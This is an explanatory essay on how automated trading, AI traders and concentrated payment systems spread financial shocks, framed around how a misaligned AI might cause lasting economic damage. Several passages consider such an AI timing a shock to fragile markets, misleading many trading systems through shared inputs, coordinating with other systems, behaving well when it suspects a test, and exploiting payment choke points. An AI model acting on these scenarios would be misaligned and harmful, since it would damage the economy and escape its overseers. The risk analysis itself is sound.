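Whether the loop dies out depends on how much extra selling each fall causes. If a 1% fall leads to sales that push the price down another 0.5%, and each further fall is half the size of the one before, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2%. In general, if each fall causes another *k* times as large, the total is 1/(1 − *k*) times the original. With *k* at 0.9, a 1% fall becomes 10%. With *k* at 1 or more, the price keeps falling until new buyers arrive or someone halts trading. Thin liquidity raises *k*, so a market that absorbed a large sale in the morning may collapse after a smaller one in the afternoon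 if liquidity has thinned in between.

A crash of this kind can happen without any bad news. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang in which intermediaries have to pay to stay in the market all the time. The intermediaries therefore keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden rush of sellers, and the price has to fall a long way before anyone will buy.

The loop usually ends because the low price attracts buyers. Someone who thinks a share is worth $40 will pay $30 for it, but first wants to check whether the company has just announced bad news, and a program can sell faster than a person can check. In its response to the joint report, CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with letting buyers return. The timing supports this, though CME was praising its own safeguard and nobody can know what would have happened without it. Five seconds is also too short for most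 people to check the news, so the auction that followed, and programs that recalculated their prices, may have mattered more than human judgement.

Borrowed money makes the loop much stronger. On a crypto exchange, a trader might put up $1,000 and borrow enough to hold $10,000 of a coin. If the coin falls by nearly 10%, the trader's own money is almost gone, and a program immediately sells the position to protect the lender. Forced sales like this deepened the crypto crash of Friday 10 October 2025, which began when President Trump threatened new tariffs on China and investors moved out of risky assets. CVJ.CH's *Krypto Flash Crash Recap* (2025) describes how large investors withdrew and forced sales then hit a thin market. Those sales lowered prices and triggered more, until some coins had no buyers for a few seconds. About $20 billion of positions were liquidated in a few hours, most of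 them in a short burst. On some exchanges, certain coins fell by up to 90%, then rebounded strongly within minutes.

### Six shocks since 2010

Other automated markets have had similar accidents, with very different triggers:

| Event | Trigger | Size | Duration | Spread | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty software release | Over 4 million trades in 154 stocks | 45 minutes | Some US share prices, but mainly one firm | $440 million or more for Knight |
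| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | No single cause found | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points and rebounded | 12 minutes | Treasury bonds and futures | No major loss identified |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | No single cause found | About 9% against the dollar | Mostly reversed within about 10 minutes | Currency spot and futures markets | Losses for those who sold near the low |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Trader's typing error | $1.4 billion of shares sold | A few minutes | Several European share markets | $48 million for Citigroup, plus fines |
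| False tariff headline, 7 April 2025 | False report on X | S&P 500 up about 6%, or $2.4 trillion | About half an hour | The whole US share market | Losses for those who bought near the high |
| Crypto liquidations, 10 October 2025 | Tariff threat, then forced sales | About $20 billion of positions | A few hours | Many coins and exchanges | Liquidated positions |

Knight Capital was one of the largest US share-trading firms. Tucker Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, puts its loss at $440 million, nearly four times its 2011 profit, and blames a single line of code. The SEC's 2013 order puts the loss above $460 million and describes a mistake in installing the software. Knight's staff copied a new program to seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the new instructions activated an old function that kept sending orders even after they had been filled. Knight traded 397 million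 shares while trying to handle 212 customer orders. Its engineers then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made them malfunction too.

The Treasury and sterling episodes are harder to explain. In October 2014, prices in the market for US government debt, probably the most liquid in the world, shot up and yields dropped, then both moves almost entirely reversed. The US regulators' 2015 joint staff report found no single cause. The pound fell just after midnight in London, when few people were trading it. In its 2017 report, the BIS likewise thought a combination of factors was to blame, including automatic selling linked to options.

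The trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. According to the British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, its controls blocked $255 billion and let through $189 billion. The remaining order went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled it. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%. The algorithm's slow selling limited the damage, whereas Waddell & Reed's program had sped up as the market got worse.

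In April 2025 the shock was a false report about tariffs. According to *لغز 15 دقيقة.. تريليونات تتأرجح في وول ستريت*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan which wrongly dates the event to March 2026, a small account on X reported that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. A better-known account repeated it, and then news organisations including Reuters did. The S&P 500 rose by about 6% in ten minutes. The White House denied the report at 10:40 a.m., and about $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion gain disappeared within minutes. Investors were desperate for tariff news that week, so the same report might have moved prices much less in a calmer month.

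The same article covers a real case from March 2026. At 6:50 one morning, trading in S&P 500 and oil futures suddenly jumped. About 15 minutes later, Trump announced talks with Iran and said he had called off planned strikes on Iranian energy facilities. S&P 500 futures then rose by more than 2.5% and oil fell by about 6%. The early trading raised suspicions that someone knew about the announcement in advance. Al Bayan attributes the speed of such moves partly to algorithms, but it is describing markets in general.

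No regulator appears to have attributed any of these events, or any other flash crash up to October 2026, to an AI system's own decisions. This is weaker evidence against AI involvement than it sounds, because investigators could not agree on a cause for some of the episodes in the table, and trading firms do not have to tell the public whether a program that sold during a panic used machine learning. In July 2026 Tobias Adrian, the departing head of the capital markets department at the International Monetary Fund, warned that AI used by market participants could lead to herding and flash crashes, according to the German report *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026).

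### Why some losses last

A price recovery doesn't reverse the trades made during a crash. Anyone who sold sterling at the bottom on 7 October 2016 still had their loss after the pound recovered. The buyer made an equal profit, so the market as a whole was not much poorer. Even in April 2025, most of the $2.4 trillion change in market value was on shares that nobody sold in those minutes.

Other traders gained what Knight lost by buying high and selling low, but the loss nearly destroyed the firm and ruined its shareholders. Within a week Knight needed $400 million from a group of investors, who took most of the company, and the following year it merged with a competitor, Getco. Knight had handled roughly a tenth of US share trading, but its collapse interrupted the market for no more than a morning because its customers sent their orders to other firms while it recovered.

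Crises driven by debt develop more slowly than sudden market crashes and do far more harm. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by 22.6% in one day, several times the fall of May 2010, yet the US economy kept growing. From late 2007 American share prices fell by more than half over 17 months, and the economy went into a deep recession. Much of the difference came from who had borrowed, and against what. A bank that owns $100 of mortgages, funded by $97 of loans and $3 of its own money, is insolvent once those mortgages lose more than 3% of their value. If the mortgages recover in 20 minutes, its lenders probably won't ask for their money back. If they stay down for a year, lenders refuse to renew their loans and the bank stops lending, so even firms that never owned a mortgage cannot borrow to pay their staff.

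Economists have found this pattern in crises other than 2008. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Jordà, Schularick and Taylor used about 140 years of data from advanced economies and found that collapses in share and house prices did much more economic damage when they followed a credit boom. In a 2014 study of 100 banking crises, Reinhart and Rogoff found that income per person took about eight years on average to return to its earlier peak. No flash crash has had a comparable effect.

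The crypto crash falls between the two kinds of event. Prices rebounded within minutes, as in a flash crash, but by then the lenders' programs had already sold the borrowers' coins. In ordinary finance, a broker often gives a customer hours or days to add margin, so a short dip passes before the deadline. If more lenders automated these decisions and gave borrowers only seconds, brief price falls would cause permanent losses more often.

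### What an AI would need for lasting damage

Flash crashes spread quickly and fairly widely, but a misaligned AI trying to cripple an economy would gain little from a price fall that reversed before most people had heard of it. Keeping prices down would also be expensive, because the AI would have to keep selling to people who think they are getting a bargain. A trader who sold $1.9 billion of futures, as Waddell & Reed's program had done by the time of the pause, and then bought them back at a 3% higher price would lose $57 million. Waddell & Reed also owned shares that gained value in the rebound, which would help offset such a loss.

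A brief shock could do lasting harm if the financial system was already fragile. The AI might wait until banks or investment funds had borrowed heavily and their lenders were ready to withdraw their money. Christiano's cascade begins in conditions like these. But most of the damage would then come from debt that people had built up over years, and the AI would only have chosen when it happened. The AI's shock might also be unnecessary, since indebted financial systems have collapsed many times without anyone trying to cause it.

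Repeated crashes might do more damage than a single one by driving investors away. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2010 that some people blamed the flash crash for slower trading in the following months. This is weak evidence, because Europe's debt crisis was also frightening investors then, and US share prices rose for most of the next decade.

The speed would be more useful to an AI that needed only a distraction. During the 2010 flash crash, traders and exchange staff spent the critical minutes working out whether their data was correct, and officials could not explain the crash for months. The false headline of 2025 moved far more value than Citigroup's mistaken order did, and nobody had to sell any shares to start the move. The headline's effect ended when the White House denied the story, which it could do easily because the story was about its own plans. A false report that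 nobody could quickly disprove might affect markets for hours, though traders would also have less reason to believe it.

The record of quick recoveries is a limited guide to a world full of capable AI. Prices recovered in 2010 because other people and programs, connected to the seller only through the market, wanted to buy. If the AI systems that dominate trading in Christiano's scenario chose to stay out of the market together, the bargain hunters who ended every crash in the table would be missing. People could still buy, but only with the money and trading systems they still controlled.

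## Would AI trading systems at different firms move together?

AI trading systems at different firms would probably make many of the same mistakes, because language models from different companies tend to be wrong about the same things. They would not always move together, though. In one experiment, identical copies of a model split into groups that made different choices when the best choice depended on what the others would do. The more alike these systems are, the fewer independent buyers there may be to end a flash crash.

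Trading systems could come to act together by three routes:

- **The same response.** Systems that share a model, training data or a news feed may react alike to an event, without taking any account of each other. If ten firms ask the same model whether an announcement is bad for bank shares, all ten may sell.
- **Learned collusion.** Programs that learn by trial and error may discover that they earn more when none of them competes hard, even though they never exchange a message.
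- **Deliberate coordination.** Systems may agree on a plan, or each may work out what the others will do and join in.

Correlated defection could result from a shared flaw that makes trading systems respond in the same way, or from deliberate coordination. Most of the experiments below examine whether systems respond in the same way, and a few examine whether they learn to collude. None tested whether trading systems would conspire against the firms that run them.

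### How many independent traders are there?

Suppose ten analysts each estimate what a share is worth. Averaging their estimates cancels much of the error if their errors are unrelated, because some guess too high and others too low, but it barely helps if they all read the same misleading report.

The correlation between two traders' errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. When *n* traders each have errors with variance *v* and an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* fully independent traders it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent traders:

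*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With ten traders and an *r* of 0.68, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.68, or 7.12, so the ten count as about 1.4 independent traders. Adding more traders barely raises that number, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is just under 1.5 here.

The claim that ten language-model forecasters are worth only 1.4 independent ones comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). The ten forecasters were copies of one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rather than forecasting events. Each copy started with $100 and bet on its answers in a simulated market. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and the market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).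 Markets of five, twenty and forty copies did about as well as the market of ten.

Copies of one model are an extreme case, and a test of misconceptions may exaggerate how often models err together. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between four model families from different developers, so ten such traders would count as about 2.2 independent ones. They traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Developers who train their models on the preferences of similar judges may therefore be making those models more alike.

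Larger commercial models show the same pattern on real forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge text, and all nine were wrong on about 5% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

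| What was compared | Average correlation | Ten would count as |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, typical range | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
| Nine models judging text | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models from four families, on misconceptions | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Copies of one model, averaged over the four families | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Ten people don't make ten independent judgments either, since they read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. Replacing them with AI would reduce the effective number of independent judgments from perhaps four to one or two. The choice of models also matters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best teams on 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus combined accurate models whose errors were less correlated.

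### Do better models trade more alike?

None of those tasks was trading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers.

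Ross and colleagues then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and fair value explained. For example, if a model usually buys ten shares when the price is $20 below fair value, but buys fourteen when analysts are also optimistic, the leftover is four shares. They compared these leftovers for all 21 pairs of models and found that they were more alike when the two models scored higher on general tests of ability. Ability and having the same developer together accounted for about half of the variation in similarity between pairs (48% or 58%, depending on the test).

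Ross and colleagues' figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48 between AI traders, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent traders. Having the same developer made no significant difference, and Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of the correlation.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four developers. If the seven came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a developer, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing one. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so the results are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The leftovers include sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, so better models may agree more partly because they read the same information correctly.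 None of the models was its developer's flagship, and the trend might be different among flagship models.

Agreement among AI traders can make a market's prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in which a share's fair value began at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were all copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The higher the proportion of AI traders, the closer the price stayed to fair value, whichever model they used.

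The result reversed when every AI trader received the same bad advice. In each round, eight comments claimed that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. When the true value rose to $120, the traders valued the share at less than its $100 price, and many sold when they should have bought. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in one with only random traders. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

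This was a harsh test. The comments gave the models an instruction as well as false information, and random traders can't be misled because they don't read anything. Real investors also fell for the false tariff headline of April 2025. But the experiment suggests that a misaligned AI might be able to move other firms' trading systems together just by influencing something they all read, without controlling the systems themselves.

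### A run on a simulated fund

A very different experiment appears to show language models not moving together. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a run on an investment fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to choose between withdrawing early and staying.

An investor who redeems gets 1. To pay out that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it is selling in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the extra cost. The fund then doubles what is left and multiplies it by the strength of the economy, a number between 0 and 1. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

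2 × strength × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, which beats redeeming. If 20 investors redeem, staying pays exactly 1. If 29 redeem, staying pays about 0.79, and the last investor should redeem too. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both stable outcomes, as they are at any strength between about 0.5 and 0.77. Redeeming is always better below that range, and staying is always better above it.

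Anand and colleagues gave these decisions to Q-learning programs and language-model investors. Q-learning programs keep a running estimate of what each action is worth and adjust it after every result. These programs played 500,000 rounds. The language-model investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. They reasoned through the problem without practice.

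The Q-learning programs moved together. In the basic game, they all redeemed when the strength was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. Their choices were much worse in a version where the fund could default. There, strength was the chance that the fund would pay out, so staying was worth the same on average as in the basic game but sometimes paid nothing. The programs learned to redeem at almost every strength, including many at which staying was clearly better.

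The way the programs learn explains why. After each result, a program keeps 90% of its old estimate and adds 10% of the new payoff. Suppose the strength is 0.8 and nobody else redeems, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. After one default the estimate drops to 1.44, and after five in a row it is about 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. Five straight defaults have a probability of only about 1 in 3,000, but they are likely to happen over thousands of rounds. The program then mostly redeems, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct its estimate. As more programs redeem, the actual payoff from staying also falls.

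The language models handled default risk well because they calculated the average payoff. They also agreed with each other whenever theory gave a single answer. In the middle range, where it didn't, they made different choices. Some copies stayed because they expected everyone to make the choice that was best for the group. Others redeemed, either because they assumed the rest were equally likely to stay or redeem, or because they were preparing for the worst.

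### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ross and colleagues measured whether different models respond alike across many scenarios. Anand and colleagues tested whether copies of one model make the same choice in a single scenario, including scenarios with no single correct answer. A group of traders can respond alike across many scenarios and still make different choices within one of them. The DeepSeek copies all redeemed when the economy was weak and all stayed when it was strong, so a correlation calculated across all scenarios would have been high for them too.

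Part of the difference between the two studies comes from averaging. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers, which removed much of the random variation between runs of a model. The fund experiment used a single answer from each investor, and when a model is about equally likely to follow either of two lines of reasoning, tiny numerical differences can determine which one it follows.

When Anand and colleagues gave each DeepSeek copy a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength, the copies reasoned more alike. Each expected the others to follow the same kind of rule, redeeming if their estimate was below some cut-off. At a strength of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but only because their estimates differed. If the economy had been clearly strong or weak, they would all have made the same choice.

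*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a preliminary draft by economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated classic experiments on herding, in which investors ignore their own information and follow the crowd. Language models herded less than people had. But models that ignore the crowd can still all sell if each reads the news and independently reaches the same conclusion.

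### Learning to collude

Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. If both rush to buy, the price quickly approaches $110 and neither earns much. Buying slowly would keep the price low for longer, letting them share a larger profit at the expense of the sellers. Each is tempted to buy faster to get more of the profit, but may hold back if doing so would lead both to rush in every later round.

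People who agreed to coordinate their trading might break the law, but programs may coordinate without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs setting prices for competing sellers reliably learned to keep prices high. Anand and colleagues report that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found related behaviour among learning programs in financial markets, and they cite evidence that language models also learn to collude when they set prices repeatedly.

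*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) summarises the fund experiment and contrasts the "win-win" outcome for colluding programs with the "lose-lose" outcome for programs that all run from a fund. Q-learning can produce either outcome, depending on the game and on what the programs happen to experience while they learn, so knowing what kind of AI a firm uses is not enough to predict which will happen.

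It is also unclear how much trading these results describe. The summary says that machine-learning algorithms do 60% to 70% of share trading in the US and other large markets. That is suspiciously close to the old estimates for high-frequency trading, where many programs followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning.

Collusion of this kind falls short of a takeover, because the programs cheat other investors but still make money for the firms that own them. It may be hard to detect, though, since investigators may find no evidence of it in the programs' messages.

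### Why AI might make crises worse

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In its model, each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, a number that is usually between 0 and 1. Running pays 0. Staying always costs *c* and earns *b* only if there is no crisis, so it pays *b* − *c* without a crisis and −*c* in one.

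Nobody knows the resilience exactly, and each investor has a slightly different estimate of it. An investor whose estimate puts her on the border between running and staying can't tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates, so any share of runners, from none to all, looks equally likely to her. If resilience is 0.4, she sees a 40% chance that the system survives. If staying costs her *c* and earns *b* when the system survives, it is worth *b* × resilience − *c* to her. She is indifferent when resilience equals *c*/*b*, and a crisis occurs below that threshold. If staying costs 2 and earns 5, the threshold is 0.4.

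AI may give investors more precise private estimates of resilience. This leaves the threshold at 0.4 but makes the switch more abrupt, because nearly all investors run when resilience is just below the threshold and nearly all stay when it is just above. AI may also lead investors to rely more on the same public information. If that information is precise enough compared with their private estimates, there is no longer a single threshold, and at some levels of resilience either a full run or no run could happen.

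Speed is the third change. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI investors always succeed when they try to run, whereas people succeed only with probability *p*. If AI makes up a share *μ* of investors, the threshold becomes:

(*c*/*b*) × ((1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*)

When *c*/*b* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 if all the investors are human, 0.3 if half are AI and 0.4 if all are AI. People's failed attempts protect the system by leaving money in it, and faster investors remove that protection.

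### Testing the model's assumptions

The effect of speed depends heavily on *p*. If people already succeed 95% of the time, replacing all of them with AI raises the threshold only from 0.38 to 0.40. *p* may be close to 95% in markets where people already use programs to sell. AI would make more difference for the many bank depositors and fund investors who still have to notice a problem, decide what to do and fill in a form.

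The model also can't show how fast a crisis would unfold, because everyone in it decides once, at the same moment. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours. That is plausible given how fast programs trade, but the estimate doesn't come from the model.

They assume, without measuring it, that AI systems rely on common data and methods. They note that many firms buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and that mid-sized firms will probably buy ready-made AI while the largest build their own. The correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 between different models give the assumption some support.

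The fund experiment only partly fits Danielsson and Uthemann's argument. When DeepSeek's copies had precise private estimates, they switched sharply near the threshold the model predicts. But when they all had the same public figure, they made different choices, although shared information is supposed to help AI investors coordinate. The Q-learning programs did coordinate on the public figure, and once default was possible they withdrew at levels of strength where a rational investor would have stayed. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI is a rational agent that maximises its payoff, but trading programs that learn from a limited run of results may not behave that way.

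They expect AI to absorb small shocks and make ordinary days calmer, but also to bring more extreme events. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI traders likewise improved prices until someone misled all of them at once.

### Would different goals and data keep firms apart?

Real trading firms have different goals. A pension fund may hold a share for decades, a market maker wants to end the day owning very little, and a hedge fund may be waiting for others to panic so that it can buy cheaply. They also have different customers, holdings and private data. Even if they all used the same model, they would ask it different questions, and the same forecast that a share will fall today could lead one firm to sell and another to do nothing.

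Some of the experimental evidence supports this reply. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as a sceptic or an expert in the subject, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The ten copies were then equivalent to about 2 independent ones, up from 1.6. The gain was modest, but only the instructions differed between copies, and real firms differ far more. Ross and colleagues note that a main reason for similar trading across model families in their simulated market was that all the agents began with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar times. Real firms hold different amounts of each, so they would reach their limits at different times.

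These differences protect the market least in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a financial firm as maximising profit provided it does not go bankrupt. In calm markets, firms put profit first and pursue it in many ways. Once survival is in doubt, firms that have borrowed all want cash, and they sell whatever they can to get it. A pension fund with no debt can keep its original goal, so the variety that remains in a crisis comes mostly from investors with little debt.

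Private data helps a firm only if it is relevant to the question. Detailed supermarket sales figures, for example, don't help a firm judge a rumour of war. Firms may also have more in common than their managers realise, because many of them get their AI models from the same few companies.

Central banks are studying which features of AI agents make them move together. In June, the Bank for International Settlements announced *Project Logos* (2026), a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in which language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. According to Computer Weekly, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given.

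### Acting together on purpose

Leaving the fund in the experiment, like rebelling in the coup Christiano's talk describes, makes most sense when many others do it too. It is mildly encouraging that identical copies of a capable model, given identical instructions, could not settle on one outcome. But those copies played only once, could not send messages and had no common aim, because each was told to maximise its own return. When they received private estimates, they all adopted the same kind of rule without communicating. Preventing AI systems from communicating may therefore not be enough to stop them from coordinating if they reason alike.

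Measured correlations would reveal little about a plan or flaw that stays dormant. Suppose ten trading systems each make a mistake on 10% of days, independently of the others, but share a flaw that makes all ten fail on one day in a thousand. The correlation between their errors is less than 0.01, so by the formula they count as more than nine independent traders. A regulator who watched them for a year of 250 trading days would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing the joint failure. The chance would be lower if the systems were waiting for an opportunity and behaved well whenever they suspected a test.

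## How far could a failure in payments or clearing reach?

A failure at one large bank, clearing house or technology supplier could affect much of a country's financial system within a day, because a few institutions handle most payments and clearing by value. It would also hurt people more directly than a flash crash, because a company whose bank can't send payments can't pay its staff, however much money it has. How far the failure spreads depends largely on how other banks react and whether the central bank lends to them.

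### Daily values, and who carries them

The table gives approximate daily averages from the operators' statistics, mostly for 2024.

| System | Operator | What it handles | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire Funds Service | Federal Reserve Banks | Large dollar payments | $4.5 trillion |
| CHIPS | The Clearing House, owned by large banks | Large dollar payments, many of them international | $1.9 trillion |
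| T2 | Central banks of the euro area | Large euro payments | About €2 trillion |
| CHAPS | Bank of England | Large sterling payments | £344 billion |
| CLS | CLS, owned by banks | Both sides of currency trades | Over $7 trillion |
| Depository Trust Company | DTCC | US shares and other securities | $600 billion |
| Fixed Income Clearing Corporation | DTCC | US government bonds, and loans secured on them | $8 trillion to $10 trillion |
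| Euroclear group | Euroclear | European and international securities | About €4.5 trillion |

Adding these values together would count some transactions twice, since a bond trade may go through a clearing house and then be paid for over Fedwire. Much of the value also comes from overnight loans between banks and funds, which are repaid the next morning. The US economy produced about $29 trillion of goods and services in 2024, and Fedwire moves that much in under seven working days. A one-day stoppage would therefore delay payments worth far more than the output the economy would lose.

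Few banks connect directly to some of these systems. CHIPS has about 40 members, slightly more than CHAPS. Thousands of banks can use Fedwire, but *The Topology of Interbank Payment Flows* (Soramäki et al., 2007) found that 66 of the roughly 5,000 banks active on a typical day in early 2004 accounted for three quarters of the value transferred. Within that group, 25 banks formed a core in which almost every bank paid almost every other.

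The Bank of England supervises only three British clearing houses and one British securities depository. Three of the country's payment systems also depend on one technology company, Vocalink, which built and runs the computer systems for Bacs, which carries wages, benefits and direct debits, for Faster Payments, which carries online and mobile transfers, and for LINK, which lets people withdraw cash from other banks' machines. One fault at Vocalink could interrupt all three. The Bank recently fined the company £11.9 million for failing to comply fully with a direction, an order the Bank uses to make firms fix serious weaknesses.

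### How three banks can block each other's payments

Suppose banks A, B and C each have $10 million in their accounts at the central bank. A has to pay B $100 million today, B has to pay C $100 million, and C has to pay A $100 million. After all three payments, every bank would have what it started with. But a real-time gross settlement system settles each payment separately, and no bank has enough money to pay first. In this situation, called payment gridlock, each bank waits for the payment it is owed and none of the $300 million moves.

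The central bank can end the gridlock by lending A $90 million for a few minutes. A pays B, B pays C, C pays A, and A repays the loan. The system's software can also find the circle and settle all three payments at the same moment, without a loan.

Neither remedy works if C's computers can receive payments but cannot send them. Suppose the central bank has lent A the $90 million and A has paid B. If B now pays C, the $100 million stays in C's account, and A cannot repay its loan. If B hears about C's problem and keeps the money, B is safer, but A still gets nothing. In both cases, the fault at C leaves A short of cash, even though both banks are solvent.

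American banks are less exposed to ordinary gridlock than they were before 2008. At that time they kept less than $20 billion at the Federal Reserve overnight and sent over $2 trillion a day through Fedwire, so they reused the same money more than a hundred times a day and relied heavily on daytime credit from the Fed. At the end of 2025 they held around $3 trillion at the Fed. But some banks still hold much less than others relative to their payments, and even a system with plenty of cash can run short if one large bank stops sending payments.

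An AI agent managing a bank's cash, like the one in the BIS experiment, could add to gridlock by delaying payments too often. CHAPS limits such delays by setting targets for the share of each day's payments, by value, that its members should send by certain times. An agent could still delay payments within those targets, but this would have little effect unless the agent worked for one of the largest banks or agents at several banks delayed payments together.

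### An attack on one of the five busiest banks

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated what would happen if a cyberattack stopped a large bank from sending payments. They took Fedwire payment records from 2018 and recalculated each day as if one of the five most active banks had received payments normally but sent none. They assumed that all the other banks made the same payments as they actually had that day.

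Eisenbach and colleagues then calculated how much money every other bank would have had left that evening. For example, a bank might start the day with $5 billion, send $20 billion and be due to receive $20 billion. If $4 billion of that was due from the attacked bank, it would end the day with $1 billion. They counted a bank as impaired if its balance dropped far below its usual level.

On average, an attack on one of the top five banks impaired banks holding 38% of the assets in the rest of the network. A few very large banks can hold much of that 38%, so the share of banks by number would be smaller. The effect varied with the date, because payments are much heavier on some days than others. An attacker who could choose the date would do more damage than average.

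Eisenbach and colleagues also considered what would happen if worried banks held back their own payments, which economists call hoarding liquidity. Hoarding limits how much money gets stuck at the attacked bank, but it deprives banks that the attack had not touched of money. The missed payments could then exceed 2.5 times US daily GDP, or roughly $140 billion to $200 billion in 2018, depending on whether weekends count as days of production. That is still a small part of the nearly $3 trillion that Fedwire was handling each day. Whether ordinary people noticed would depend on whether the missed payments included wages and supplier bills or were mostly loans between banks.

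Eisenbach and colleagues also worked backwards to find the smallest failures that would impair a significant part of the system, and found that an attack on banks with less than $10 billion of assets could be enough. They warned that technology suppliers add to the danger by connecting banks that otherwise have little to do with each other. Several small banks using the same AI agent from the same supplier could therefore fail at the same time.

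The 38% figure is for a day on which nobody responds. In practice, the attacked bank would try other ways of sending payments, the other banks would stop paying it, and the Fed would lend to banks that ran short of funds.

### A real attack on a supplier

An actual cyberattack shows how much such responses can help. In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Kotidis and Schreft (2022) studied an attack that lasted several days and disabled an unnamed technology company that banks used to send payments. They used confidential daily records to compare the company's customers with other banks, so that anything affecting all banks that week would not distort the result.

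The company's customers sent fewer payments over Fedwire than the comparison group, even though many switched to backup methods. Other banks therefore received less money than they expected. They covered the shortfall with reserves or borrowing and kept making payments, so the shortage did not spread much beyond them.

This outcome is encouraging, but it came about partly because the banks had spare cash, lenders trusted them, and everyone could see that the problem was technical. In Eisenbach and colleagues' second scenario, banks hoard cash because they are unsure what is happening. An attacker who kept banks uncertain about which of them had a problem might cause more damage than one who only disabled a supplier.

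Regulators have begun to treat such suppliers as part of the financial system. British authorities will be able to oversee the most important ones directly once the Treasury designates them as critical third parties. The Bank of England said in June 2026 that the Treasury expected to designate the first before the end of the year.

### How margin calls spread stress

Clearing houses spread stress differently, by demanding cash from firms whose own systems are working normally. They ask for two kinds of margin. Variation margin covers the change in a position's value since the last payment, and the clearing house passes it on to whoever gained. Initial margin is a deposit the clearing house holds against future losses. The clearing house usually asks for more initial margin when prices become more volatile.

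Suppose a fund has bought $100 million of government bond futures. Initial margin is 3%, so the fund has deposited $3 million. Bond prices fall by 5% in a day, so the fund owes $5 million in variation margin and its position is worth $95 million. Because the market has become more volatile, the clearing house raises initial margin to 6%, or $5.7 million, and the fund must add $2.7 million to its deposit. In total, it must pay $7.7 million by the next morning.

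If the fund has only $4 million in cash, it must raise the other $3.7 million, perhaps by selling bonds it owns. One fund's sales hardly affect bond prices, but if hundreds of funds sell, prices fall. Each fall triggers new margin calls and lowers the value of any bonds pledged as collateral, which leads to more selling. The same loop occurs in a flash crash, but over minutes instead of days.

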